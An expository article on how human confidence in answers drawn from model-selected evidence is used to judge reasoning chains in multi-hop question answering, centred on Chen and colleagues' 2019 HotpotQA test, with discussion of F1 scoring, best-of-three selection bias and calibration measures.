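# Human confidence in answers drawn from model-selected evidence as a test of explanations in question answering

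## Answering questions from selected evidence

Question answering is a language-processing task in which a computer system answers questions asked in ordinary language. In one common form, the system also receives a text, usually some paragraphs of Wikipedia, and has to find the answer there. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) set the pattern for much of this work with more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) wrote about Wikipedia passages. Every answer had to be a stretch of words from the passage. For example, given a passage about rain and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the system should return "gravity".

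An answer alone gives users little basis for judging it, so many systems also present a few sentences from the text, called the selected evidence, to support it. One way to judge this evidence is an evidence-only test, in which people see only the question and the selected evidence, write down an answer, and rate how likely they think it is to be right. Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, ran such a test on fifty questions and took the result as a sign that their system had picked good sentences. The value of such a result depends partly on what the sentences are meant to do.

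### From a film to a government post

One of the questions in HotpotQA, a dataset from 2018, asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. A reader has to get from the film to the actress, and from the actress to her post. Three sentences in the accompanying text do the job. In paraphrase:

1. *Kiss and Tell* is a 1945 comedy with the 17-year-old Shirley Temple as Corliss Archer.
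2. Shirley Temple was an American actress (the opening of her own article).
3. As an adult she was US ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia, and also Chief of Protocol of the United States.

The dataset's answer is "Chief of Protocol". This is a multi-hop question, meaning it is written so that answering it requires combining facts from more than one place. Shirley Temple links those facts. The middle sentence is needed to identify the "she" in the last sentence, even though it looks dispensable.

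The three sentences in this order form a reasoning chain, an ordered series of sentences meant to lead from the question to the answer. Chen and colleagues describe a second chain for the same question, which starts from *A Kiss for Corliss*, a 1949 sequel that also starred Temple. If she was in the sequel, she probably played Corliss in the original too. They count this chain as valid but grant that its support is weaker. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) set a stricter standard in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, requiring the pieces of text to entail that the answer is correct. The second chain fails that standard because another actress could have played Corliss in the first film. It still leads to the right answer, and someone who saw only those sentences might well give that answer without hesitation.

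### Scoring an answer

The usual score for a short answer is answer F1, which measures the overlap between its words and those of a reference answer. The scoring program puts both in lower case, strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and counts the words they share. Precision $P$ is the number of shared words divided by the length of the given answer. Recall $R$ is the same number divided by the length of the reference. Then

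$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

usually multiplied by 100. The recipe dates from SQuAD, and *BOS Summary* (2026) still prints it in this form.

Suppose a person answers the Corliss Archer question with "Chief of Protocol of the United States", which is entirely correct. Without "the", the answer has six words, and three of them match the reference (which has only one "of"). So $P = 3/6$, $R = 3/3$, and $F_1 = 2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5 = 0.67$, or 67 out of 100.

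A wrong answer can score just as high. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) prints a model's response to the same question that ends in "Chief of Staff". Two of its three words match, which again gives 67. The answer "ambassador to Ghana" scores zero, even though Temple did hold that government position according to the same sentence. Such accidents may matter little over thousands of questions, but over fifty, a single answer that gets 0 when it should have got 100 lowers the average by two points.

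### The selector and the reader

In Chen and colleagues' system, a selector picks sentences from the full text, and a reader answers from those sentences alone. Mavi and colleagues write the general design as two functions. The selector $g$ takes the question $q$ and the set $C$ of all the pieces of text supplied, and returns a small subset $P_q = g(q, C)$. The reader $h$ then returns the answer $h(q, P_q)$. For the Corliss Archer question, $C$ is ten paragraphs and a good $P_q$ is the three sentences above.

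One reason to select evidence first is to save computation, since a slow and careful model can then process three sentences instead of ten paragraphs. Another is that a person can inspect the selected sentences, which are the only part of the supplied text that the reader model receives. This constrains the answer, but less than it may seem to. The selector processes the full text, so its selection may in effect determine the answer before the reader model runs. The reader model may also use information from its training that isn't in the selected evidence.

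Chen and colleagues call their extracted chains a strong "intermediate abstraction", meaning a short representation between the input and the answer that keeps what is needed to answer. It can take forms other than copied sentences. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) describes a question-answering system in which a planning step splits the question into smaller ones, separate agents search for the answer to each, and the final step receives only the list of small questions with their answers. For the running example, that list would be roughly "Who portrayed Corliss Archer? Shirley Temple. What government position did she hold? Chief of Protocol." It is shorter than the three sentences and easier to follow, but a person who doubts it has nothing to check it against.

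### HotpotQA and WikiHop

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, wanted questions that a system could not answer by matching them to one sentence. They showed crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked for a question that needed both. Most pairs were joined by a hyperlink. Others came from lists of similar things, such as basketball players, and led to comparison questions. They collected 112,779 questions in total. In the standard setting, each question comes with the two paragraphs needed to answer it, shuffled among eight distractors that an automatic search retrieved because their wording resembled the question's. For example, the text that *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) reproduces for the Corliss Archer question includes sentences about the Lord High Treasurer and the Secretary of State for Constitutional Affairs,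 two British government positions that don't help answer it.

The worker who wrote each question also marked the sentences needed to answer it, an average of 2.4 per question. These supporting facts are the closest thing the dataset has to a correct selection, but they are one person's judgement. When Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers redo a sample of 1,000 questions, the workers agreed less about the supporting facts than about the answers.

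Yang and colleagues also measured how much perfect evidence selection would help their own model. Its answer F1 was 58.28 with all ten paragraphs, 63.58 with only the two needed paragraphs, and 66.98 with only the supporting facts. Perfect selection thus raised F1 by nearly nine points, but the model still scored far below the original crowdworkers, who scored 91.40 against the later workers' answers on the sample.

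WikiHop, introduced in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017), is smaller and was built more mechanically. Each of its 51,318 items is a database fact with one slot left blank, such as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai. The system reads about 14 short documents and chooses from a list of candidates, about 20 on average. In this example, one document places the gardens in Mumbai, another places Mumbai in India, and others mention Iran, Pakistan and Somalia. WikiHop has no marked sentences, but the method used to build it identifies which documents lead to the correct answer. When Welbl and colleagues gave a reading model only those documents, its accuracy rose from 42.9 to 57.9 percent.

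Some of that gain comes more from removing wrong candidates than from better reading. Documents chosen because they lead to India tend not to mention Iran or Pakistan, so the selection removes those candidates along with irrelevant text. Welbl and colleagues make the same point, noting that their reading models did well when there were few plausible false candidates. The same could easily be true of a person in an evidence-only test, who never sees the alternatives that the selector left out.

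Both datasets are included here mainly as historical background, because the 2019 test drew its questions from HotpotQA and its system trained on both. HotpotQA is still heavily used, now to train search agents, which are language models that issue their own queries and reason over the results. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on all of HotpotQA's 90,447 training questions, while *HindSearch* (2026) and *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) mix them with a second question set. The first paper sets the agent's reward to the answer's F1 score when that score is at least 0.3, so "Chief of Staff" would receive two thirds of the full reward.

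It is also still routinely used as a test. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) lists it among three standard benchmarks for multi-hop questions and samples 1,000 of its questions. Audits have found flaws in it, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) names it among fifteen benchmarks with errors in their reference answers. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 300 of its questions to three current models, which answered 81.2 percent correctly on average. The 2018 model matched the reference answer exactly on 44 percent. The samples differ, and the scoring may too, but the 2018 and 2019 results on how well machines read are plainly out of date. The results on people are less dated, because a person given three sentences about Shirley Temple is in much the same position now as then.

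### Three uses of selected evidence

The most direct test of selected evidence is whether a person can answer the question from it. The person writes an answer without seeing the system's, and that answer is scored by F1 or judged for correctness. The answer has to come from the selected sentences, but some people already know it. Welbl and colleagues' annotator knew 9 percent of the answers to 100 WikiHop questions before reading anything.

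Users of a working system usually have its answer already and want to know whether to believe it, so the evidence should help them check. Welbl and colleagues used this kind of task to clean up their dataset. Crowdworkers saw a query and its answer combined into a statement of fact, along with the chain of documents behind it, and said whether the fact followed from the documents. When a majority agreed, the verdict was "follows" in 59.8 percent of cases, "likely" in 14.2 percent and "does not follow" in 25.9 percent. Agreement between workers was only fair (a kappa of 0.253, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

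Evidence that is easy to answer from does not always help people catch a system's mistakes. If a system says "Chief of Staff" and shows the three Temple sentences, an attentive user will notice the error. But if it shows a misleading selection that points to its wrong answer, a person who answers from those sentences will probably make the same error, perhaps confidently, and a person who checks the answer against them will find nothing wrong.

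The last requirement is that the evidence show what the model used. Asking people how confident they are does not measure this. A model may recall Temple's post from its training data or take a shortcut. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, note that only one actress in the ten paragraphs has a government position, so a model hardly needs the film to find the answer. Testing what the model used requires changing its input. Tao and colleagues took questions that their models had answered correctly and deleted the needed evidence one piece at a time. On HotpotQA, the deletion prevented a correct answer only 16.6 percent of the time.

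In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) asked the model each step of a question separately. When everything was in English, Gemma-3-27B, an openly available Google model, failed the first step on about a tenth of the full questions it answered correctly. With Chinese questions and at least one document in another language, the share was about a third. The model still used the first document in these cases. When Meng and colleagues erased its words, the probability of the correct answer fell, often by more than for questions where the model had managed both steps. In their opening example, which is again Corliss Archer, the sentence about the film can therefore contribute to the answer even when the model cannot say who played her.

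## A 2019 test of extracted reasoning chains

Chen and colleagues built their system partly because they distrusted high scores on multi-hop questions, which models can reach by taking shortcuts. They hoped a model would be easier to check if it had to pick its sentences before answering.

Min, Zhong and colleagues had already used a two-stage design in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018). They went through fifty SQuAD questions by hand and found that 92 percent of the answerable ones needed only one sentence. They then trained a selector that scored each sentence separately. With one of their reader models, answering from the selected sentences was 3.6 times as fast as answering from the full paragraph, and F1 fell only from 79.9 to 79.8. Separate scoring is less promising for the Corliss Archer question, because the sentence about Shirley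 Temple's posts looks relevant only once it is clear that Temple played Corliss. Chen and colleagues therefore wanted a selector that uses each sentence it picks to choose the next.

### Making chains to learn from

Such a selector needs example chains to learn from, and there were none. HotpotQA's supporting facts come in no particular order, and WikiHop lacks even those. *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (2019) notes that none of the multi-hop datasets released by then included true reasoning chains. Chen and colleagues generated approximate ones automatically:

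1. A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds the names of people, places, works and so on, marks the names in every sentence.
2. Each sentence becomes a point in a graph. A line joins two sentences if they share a name or stand in the same paragraph. Names that turn up more than five times are ignored, since something like "United States" connects sentences that have little to do with each other.
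3. Starting from the question, a search lists every path that could lead to the answer.
4. One of these paths becomes the training chain. It is either the shortest path or the one whose words overlap most with the question.

The sentence about the film shares two names with the Corliss Archer question and "Shirley Temple" with the opening of Temple's article. The sentence about her government posts calls her only "she", so it shares no names with the others, but the search can reach it because it is in the same paragraph as that opening.

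Chen and colleagues call these chains "oracles" because the search uses the correct answer, which a working system would not have. The chains are rough, because two sentences can share a name without being relevant to each other, and the shortest path often skips a step. Shortest-path chains average 1.6 sentences, against 2.4 for the supporting facts. If every chain has at least one sentence, that average means that roughly four in ten or more have exactly one. These single-sentence chains go straight from a name in the question to a sentence with the answer. The question-overlap rule is meant to prevent this by favouring chains that cover more of the question. It raises the average length to 1.9 sentences, and agreement with the supporting facts (again an F1 score, but over sentences) from 58.5 to 63.9.

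### Choosing one sentence at a time

The selector starts with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes the question together with one paragraph at a time, and the system turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Because BERT processes the whole paragraph at once, the vector for "she was US ambassador" can carry some information about who "she" is. This context seems to matter, since the reader model's answer F1 fell from 65.5 to 60.2 when Chen and colleagues had BERT process each sentence without its paragraph.

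A second network, called a pointer network, then picks sentences from the whole collection. At step $t$ it gives each sentence $i$ a score $\alpha_i$ that depends on the question and on the sentences already picked, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(c_t = i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}},$$

where $c_t$ is the sentence picked at step $t$. Training adjusts the network to make the next sentence of the training chain more probable. Its penalty at each step is $-\log P(c_t^* \mid c_1^*, \dots, c_{t-1}^*)$, with the asterisks marking the training chain. After training, the selector needs neither the graph nor the answer. Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on top of this, and it did not help.

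Always taking the most probable next sentence can lead to a poor chain. Suppose sentence A has probability 0.5 as a first pick and B has 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.3 and the best after B has 0.9. The chain through B is more than twice as probable (0.36 against 0.15). The system therefore uses beam search, keeping five partial chains at each step and ending with a ranked list of five chains.

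The reader is a larger version of BERT. It takes the question and the selected sentences and predicts where the answer begins and ends in them, or whether the answer is yes or no. For WikiHop, it scores the listed candidates. In the best version of the system, the reader gets the sentences of all five chains, merged and cut off at five sentences. Comparison questions need this merging. For example, for a question about the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion, the selector produced one single-sentence chain about each building, and only the merged text had both.

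### What the reader model scored

On HotpotQA's development questions, the reader did better the more often its evidence contained the answer:

| Evidence given to the reader model | Sentences (average) | Contains the answer | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked chain | 2.0 | 76.3% | 66.0 |
| Top five chains, merged | 3.2 | 88.1% | 70.3 |
| Supporting facts | 2.4 | 100% | 75.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their selector is close to the limit on this dataset, since replacing it with the human annotation would gain only about five points. That is fair for this reading model, though a stronger one might gain more from the human-annotated sentences. The table also omits the same model's score with all ten paragraphs, so it does not show whether selection helped or hurt. Their system reached 76.5 percent accuracy on WikiHop's hidden test questions, well above the previous best of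 71.4, although the earlier systems did not use BERT. On HotpotQA it reached an F1 of 74.1. The best listed system reached 79.6, but it was trained on the supporting facts, which Chen and colleagues deliberately did not use.

They also tested whether picking sentences in sequence matters. Their comparison system scored each sentence independently and passed on the same number of top-scoring ones. The sequential selector scored higher by 0.3 points of accuracy on WikiHop, 1.4 points of F1 on HotpotQA (69.7 against 68.3) and 1.7 points on a harder subset of HotpotQA. They take this as a sign that sequential selection helps even with a model as strong as BERT.

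The effect is in the expected direction and is largest where it should be, but it is small, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The source of the gain is also unclear, because on HotpotQA the two selectors found the answer almost equally often (90.3 and 90.1 percent) and agreed about equally well with the supporting facts. The result concerns how to find sentences and does not show that a reader needs them in order. The merged text is hardly a chain, since the five chains are mostly rearrangements of the same few sentences.

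Writing out the reasoning steps makes little difference to current models' scores on these questions. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared 29 language models' answers with and without written-out reasoning. On HotpotQA, the reasoning changed the average score by +0.9 or −1.3 points, depending on how the models were made to answer without it. Some recent systems still separate the selector from the reader. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), one agent per paragraph extracts the relevant facts or returns "NONE", and another agent answers from the collected facts. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system that stores, for each step, a smaller question, the title of the supporting paragraph, the finding and the name that links it to the next step. A language model then checks whether the paragraph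 supports the finding, a job comparable to the one Chen and colleagues gave people in 2019.

### The human test

A reader model's score is weak evidence that people can follow the sentences. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, warned that sentences which help a model find the answer "may still fail to convince human readers". They compared their system's choices with sentences that people had marked. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recover Reasoning Chains for Multi-Hop Question Answering via Cooperative Games*, labelled whole chains by hand for MedHop, a biomedical dataset. Both methods measure agreement with an annotator, whereas Chen and colleagues measured whether people could use the sentences.

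Chen and colleagues drew fifty HotpotQA questions at random and prepared three sets of evidence for each: the shortest-path chain, the chain from their trained selector, and the supporting facts. Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question from each set and rated themselves "quite confident", "somewhat confident" or "not confident". If each set had its own three workers, as seems intended, there were 450 answers. The published results cover 150 of them, because they kept only the best of each three. In the table below, each cell gives the number of answers and their average F1. The last column gives the average F1 over all fifty questions, weighted by the counts.

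| Evidence shown | Quite confident | Somewhat confident | Not confident | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path chain | 34 / 77.7 | 7 / 68.6 | 9 / 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Extracted chain | 37 / 81.1 | 7 / 64.2 | 6 / 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Supporting facts | 33 / 78.8 | 12 / 60.0 | 5 / 88.0 | 75.2 |

The overall scores are practically identical. For the extracted chain, for example, the weighted average is $(37 \times 81.1 + 7 \times 64.2 + 6 \times 50.0)/50 = 75.0$. So the higher F1 of the confident answers in that row (81.1) doesn't mean that people did better with extracted chains, only that their better and worse answers were divided differently among the confidence levels.

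Extracted chains also produced the most "quite confident" answers, 37 against 33 for the supporting facts. With only fifty questions, this difference means very little, because the gap is 8 percentage points and its standard error is about 9. Both sets used the same questions, so comparing them question by question could be more precise. But even in the most favourable case, where only four answers changed and all changed the same way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

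Chen and colleagues call the results "quite similar" and take them as further evidence that human-annotated supporting facts may not be necessary. The small sample also weakens this claim. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in confident answers runs from 10 points in favour of the supporting facts to 26 points in favour of the extracted chains, so the test could easily have missed a fairly large difference.

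More confident answers were not always more accurate. With extracted chains, F1 fell as confidence fell. With supporting facts, however, the five "not confident" answers scored 88.0, above the confident ones at 78.8, and with the shortest-path chain, "not confident" answers scored slightly higher than "somewhat confident" ones. Across all three sets, F1 was 79.3 for the 104 "quite confident" answers, 63.4 for the 26 "somewhat confident" ones and 68.8 for the 20 "not confident" ones. High confidence went with better answers, but low confidence was a poor sign of a wrong one. The small groups support only weak conclusions. If two of the six "not confident" answers from extracted chains had scored 100 instead of 0, that group's F1 would have been 83.3, and F1 would no longer have fallen steadily with confidence.

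The paper also does not specify whether the "extracted chain" shown to workers was the top-ranked chain or the merged five. If it was the top-ranked chain, roughly a quarter of the questions would normally have come without a sentence containing the answer, yet people scored as well as they did with supporting facts, which always contain it. In that case, something other than missing information must have lowered the scores with supporting facts. Wording is a likely cause, because a correct answer with a few extra words loses points.

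### Keeping the best of three answers

For each question and evidence set, Chen and colleagues kept only the answer whose words overlapped most with the reference, along with that worker's confidence. They did this to control for workers who had "simply misunderstood the question". The concern is reasonable, because crowdworkers rush and a careless answer doesn't show that the sentences were poor evidence. But the rule also removes answers from workers whom the evidence misled.

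It also raises the scores, possibly by a lot. If each worker is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ workers is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 3$ this gives $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$, so workers who are right 60 percent of the time appear to be right about 94 percent of the time.

Real workers are not independent in this sense, because some questions are hard for everyone. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), which uses the same formula for repeated attempts by a model, gives the extreme case: if the model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, a second attempt adds nothing. In a milder case, everyone gets half the questions right and only one worker in five gets each of the others. The average worker is again right 60 percent of the time, but the best of three is right only 74 percent.

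We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how often a typical worker was right. If we treat the F1 of 75 as 75 percent right answers, the figure could have been anywhere from 37 percent, if all questions were equally hard, to 75 percent, if all three workers were always right or wrong together. We would need the individual answers to determine it, but the paper gives only the selected ones.

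A best-of-three score for people measures how often at least one of three can get the answer from the sentences. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "oracle best-of-k" for the model version, and describes it as how often the pool contains a correct output. The human score is arguably a decent test of whether the information is in the sentences. It is a bad estimate of how well one user will do, because nobody using a real system has the reference answer needed to pick out the best reader.

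Comparisons between evidence sets can also mislead when the same selection rule is applied to each. Suppose that with one set, every question has a 60 percent chance of a right answer, while with another, 70 percent of questions always succeed and the rest always fail. A single person does better with the second set, 70 to 60, but if the best of three attempts counts, the first set wins by 94 to 70. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in models, based on running several versions of a system 128 times on each of 300 HotpotQA questions. The version with the best average accuracy was not the one that solved the most questions at least once. Three attempts leave less room for such reversals than 128 do, but identical averages of 75 could still hide real differences between the evidence sets.

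The effect on confidence ratings may be worse than the effect on F1. Suppose again that workers are independently right 60 percent of the time, and that they are "quite confident" in 80 percent of their right answers and 40 percent of their wrong ones. Then 64 percent of all answers are confident, and 16 percent are confident and wrong. After keeping the best of three, 77 percent are confident and fewer than 3 percent are confident and wrong. The results therefore leave out most cases in which the sentences convince a person of a wrong answer, and these cases should most worry anyone who relies on such evidence. The published rule also does not determine whose rating counts in a tie, such as when three workers all write "Chief of Protocol" with different levels of confidence.

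### The comparisons that are missing

All three evidence sets were meant to be good. Annotators marked the supporting facts as necessary, the shortest-path chain came from a search that used the correct answer, and the selector learned from such chains. If people give similar answers with similar confidence for all three sets, the sets may be equally good, or the test may not distinguish good evidence from bad.

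Three other conditions would have helped. Giving workers no evidence would have shown how much they already knew or could guess from the question. Giving them random sentences from the same ten paragraphs would have shown how much confidence any text on the right subject produces. Giving them the full text would have shown what people lose or gain when they see only a selection.

Wang and colleagues ran two of these conditions with a model as the reader, in a paper that Chen and colleagues cite. On a multiple-choice dataset called MultiRC, their model scored 68.7 with the full text, 70.5 with five selected sentences, and 65.3 with five random sentences. Choosing the sentences rather than picking them at random therefore seems to have added only about five points. On RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese school students, accuracy was 49.9 percent with three random sentences and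 58.9 percent with three selected ones. We can't tell from these results whether people's confidence would be as insensitive to bad evidence as the model's score on MultiRC was.

For the full text, HotpotQA itself offers a rough substitute. The human F1 of 91.40 that Yang and colleagues reported comes from scoring each original worker's answer against the closest of at least three later ones. F1 is the same whichever of two answers counts as the reference, since swapping them only swaps precision and recall, and the original worker's answer is the dataset's reference answer. So this is essentially the same best-of-three calculation as in the 2019 test. (When Yang and colleagues also took the maximum over whose answer was being scored, they got 98.77 and labelled it an upper bound.)

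People who saw full paragraphs scored about 91, and people who saw a few sentences scored about 75. The missing context may explain some of the 16-point gap, but the workers and questions also differed, and HotpotQA's interface checked that answers were made up of whole words from the text, which helps them match. The gap is just as large with the supporting facts as with the extracted chains, so the selector probably didn't cause it. Giving the same workers the full text for some of the fifty questions would have taken little extra work and largely shown whether the missing context was responsible.

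### From confident answers to a strong abstraction

Chen and colleagues write that their chains let people answer "with high confidence, indicating that these are a strong intermediate abstraction for this task". They do not spell out the steps in between. One way to fill them in is:

1. When people saw only the question and an extracted chain, most were quite confident in their answers.
2. Their answers were about as accurate as those of people who saw the supporting facts.
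3. When people are confident in an answer, it is usually right.
4. The answers and the confidence came from the sentences, and not from what people already knew or could guess.
5. If people can answer correctly and confidently from some sentences, those sentences keep what a person needs to answer the question.
6. What a person needs to answer the question is also what a model needs.
7. Therefore the extracted chains are a strong intermediate abstraction for question answering.

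Chen and colleagues assert 1, 2 and 7. The first two are observations that hold only for the best of each three answers, so they are weaker than they appear in the list. The paper doesn't state premises 3 to 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the observations without something like them. The paper's own table gives mixed support for premise 3, and the no-evidence condition would have tested premise 4.

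Premise 6 is needed because an intermediate abstraction has to work for the system's reader as well as for people. Chen and colleagues have better evidence for this than human confidence, because their reader model reached an F1 of 70.3 from the merged chains. The human test is hardly needed to show that a model can answer well from these sentences, but it matters for the further idea that people can also understand and use them.

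A reader of the paper might go a step further:

8. The system got its answer by combining the sentences in the chain, much as a person would.
9. Therefore the chain shows how the system reasoned.

Chen and colleagues do not draw this conclusion from the human test. They make a similar claim elsewhere, that their model "actually shows how the answer is derived", but they base it on the model's design, in which the reader gets only the selected sentences. That design doesn't guarantee that the reader combined the sentences, or that the selector found them by following the links a person would follow.

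In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, for a question involving something South Korean, the selector's top choice was a sentence that contained the answer but did not justify it. They attribute this to overlapping words and the shared phrase "South Korean". The selector ranked the correct chain fifth. A person given the merged evidence might well find that chain, work out the right answer and feel sure of it, even though the selector had ranked a word match first.

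## Measuring confidence and comparing it with correctness

In an evidence-only test, a confident answer counts as a sign of good evidence. This makes sense only if confident people are usually right, and how often they are right varies a good deal with the questions and with what they read before answering. To check this, researchers need a confidence scale whose values they can interpret, and they need to judge every answer right or wrong. Someone has to read the answers to do this, because a right answer and a wrong one can have the same answer F1.

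### Ways of asking for confidence

The three verbal levels of the 2019 test are quick to use, and because they are ordered, researchers can check whether "quite confident" answers are right more often than "not confident" ones. But researchers can't tell from these levels whether people are too confident, because "quite confident" has no agreed value. If 80 percent of the "quite confident" answers are right, people were overconfident if they meant "practically certain" but not if they meant "about 80 percent sure".

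A Likert scale has more steps, usually five or seven, each with a label. It separates answers more finely but has the same limitation. Researchers also tend to average the steps, which assumes that "neutral" is as far from "certain" as "certain" is from "very certain". *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an experiment in which people checked claims, converted the confidence levels into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These values depend on the researchers' choice of spacing, even though they look like probabilities.

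Researchers can instead ask people for the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that their answer is right, then compare the stated probabilities with the actual rate of right answers. They need to explain the scale, because people may use 0 to mean "no idea" if the slider starts there, even though a pure guess between two options has a 50 percent chance of being right.

For numerical answers, researchers can ask for a 90 percent range. Someone unsure when Shirley Temple became ambassador to Ghana would give an earliest and a latest year, and be 90 percent sure that the true year lies between them. Over many questions, about nine ranges in ten should contain the true answer, and their width indicates how precisely people think they know it. However, the method tests only one level of confidence and doesn't work for non-numerical answers such as "Chief of Protocol". A person who knows nothing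 can also get nine in ten right by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A person is perfectly calibrated if, of all the answers they give with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is right. Real data rarely contain enough answers at each exact value, so researchers sort answers with similar confidence into $M$ bins and compute the expected calibration error,

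$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the share of right answers in that bin. Zero is perfect. The formula ignores direction, so it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

Subtracting overall accuracy from average confidence shows whether people are overconfident or underconfident. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 90 undergraduates answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, before using the questions in their main experiments. The students were right 47 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 64.3 percent, so they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points.

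That is a gap of 17 points, but Jones and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard questions. Someone choosing between two options has reason to be at least 50 percent sure of their choice, so even careful people will look overconfident on questions with 47 percent accuracy. The result shows that confidence can far exceed accuracy, but we can't infer from it the size of the gap on ordinary questions.

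Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC: the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(c_i = c_j)\Bigr],$$

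where $i$ runs over the right answers, $j$ over the wrong ones, and $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the ratings matters, so three verbal levels are enough.

A person can have one of these properties without the other. Someone who is 70 percent sure of everything, and right 70 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. This person is also 70 percent sure of every wrong answer, so I would be careful about calling people "overconfident" because they felt sure when they were wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* draws that conclusion from an average confidence above 0.6 on wrong judgements. Confidence on right judgements was generally above 0.6 too, which may indicate poor discrimination, but neither figure shows whether people were overconfident.

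The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. A person who believes an answer has probability $p$ of being right expects a score of $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$ for stating $c$, and this is lowest at $c = p$. Researchers can therefore pay people by their Brier score without giving them a reason to exaggerate.

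If we group answers by their stated confidence $c_k$, with $n_k$ answers and accuracy $a_k$ in each group and overall accuracy $a$, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a).$$

The first part penalizes poor calibration, and the second rewards groups that differ in accuracy. The third part depends only on the share of answers that are right. If better evidence raises accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, the third part falls from 0.21 to 0.09, even if people are no better at judging their own answers.

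Measures of discrimination have a related problem. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and found that none of the current measures was independent of how well people did the task. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examines seventeen such measures, many of them designed to correct for this dependence. For evidence-only tests, the simplest precaution is to compare discrimination between evidence sets on which people are about equally accurate.

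### Two evidence sets with the same average confidence

Suppose 100 people each answer one question using evidence set A, and another 100 answer the same questions using evidence set B. In both groups, 60 people say they are 90 percent sure and 40 say they are 40 percent sure.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 60 at 90% | 54 | 42 |
| Right answers among the 40 at 40% | 16 | 28 |
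| Average confidence | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Average confidence, accuracy and the number of highly confident answers are the same for both sets, so a test that reports only these would rate the sets as equal. But confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only with set A. A person who acted only on answers they were 90 percent sure of would be wrong one time in ten with set A and three times in ten with set B. Set B's Brier score is worse than the 0.21 that the same people would have got by saying "70 percent" for every answer.

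Real evidence could produce this pattern. People may notice when a selection clearly lacks a step and lower their confidence, but a sentence about the wrong actress that fits the question well may lead them to a wrong answer without their noticing.

### Background information for checking an answer

In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge a system's answers better when they have all the information needed to check them. They used HotpotQA questions that each depend on two paragraphs. Everyone saw the question, a model's answer and the paragraph containing the reference answer, and some people also saw the other paragraph, the "background". One question asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The model answers "Alicia Vikander", but the paragraph about the film does not mention that she is Swedish.

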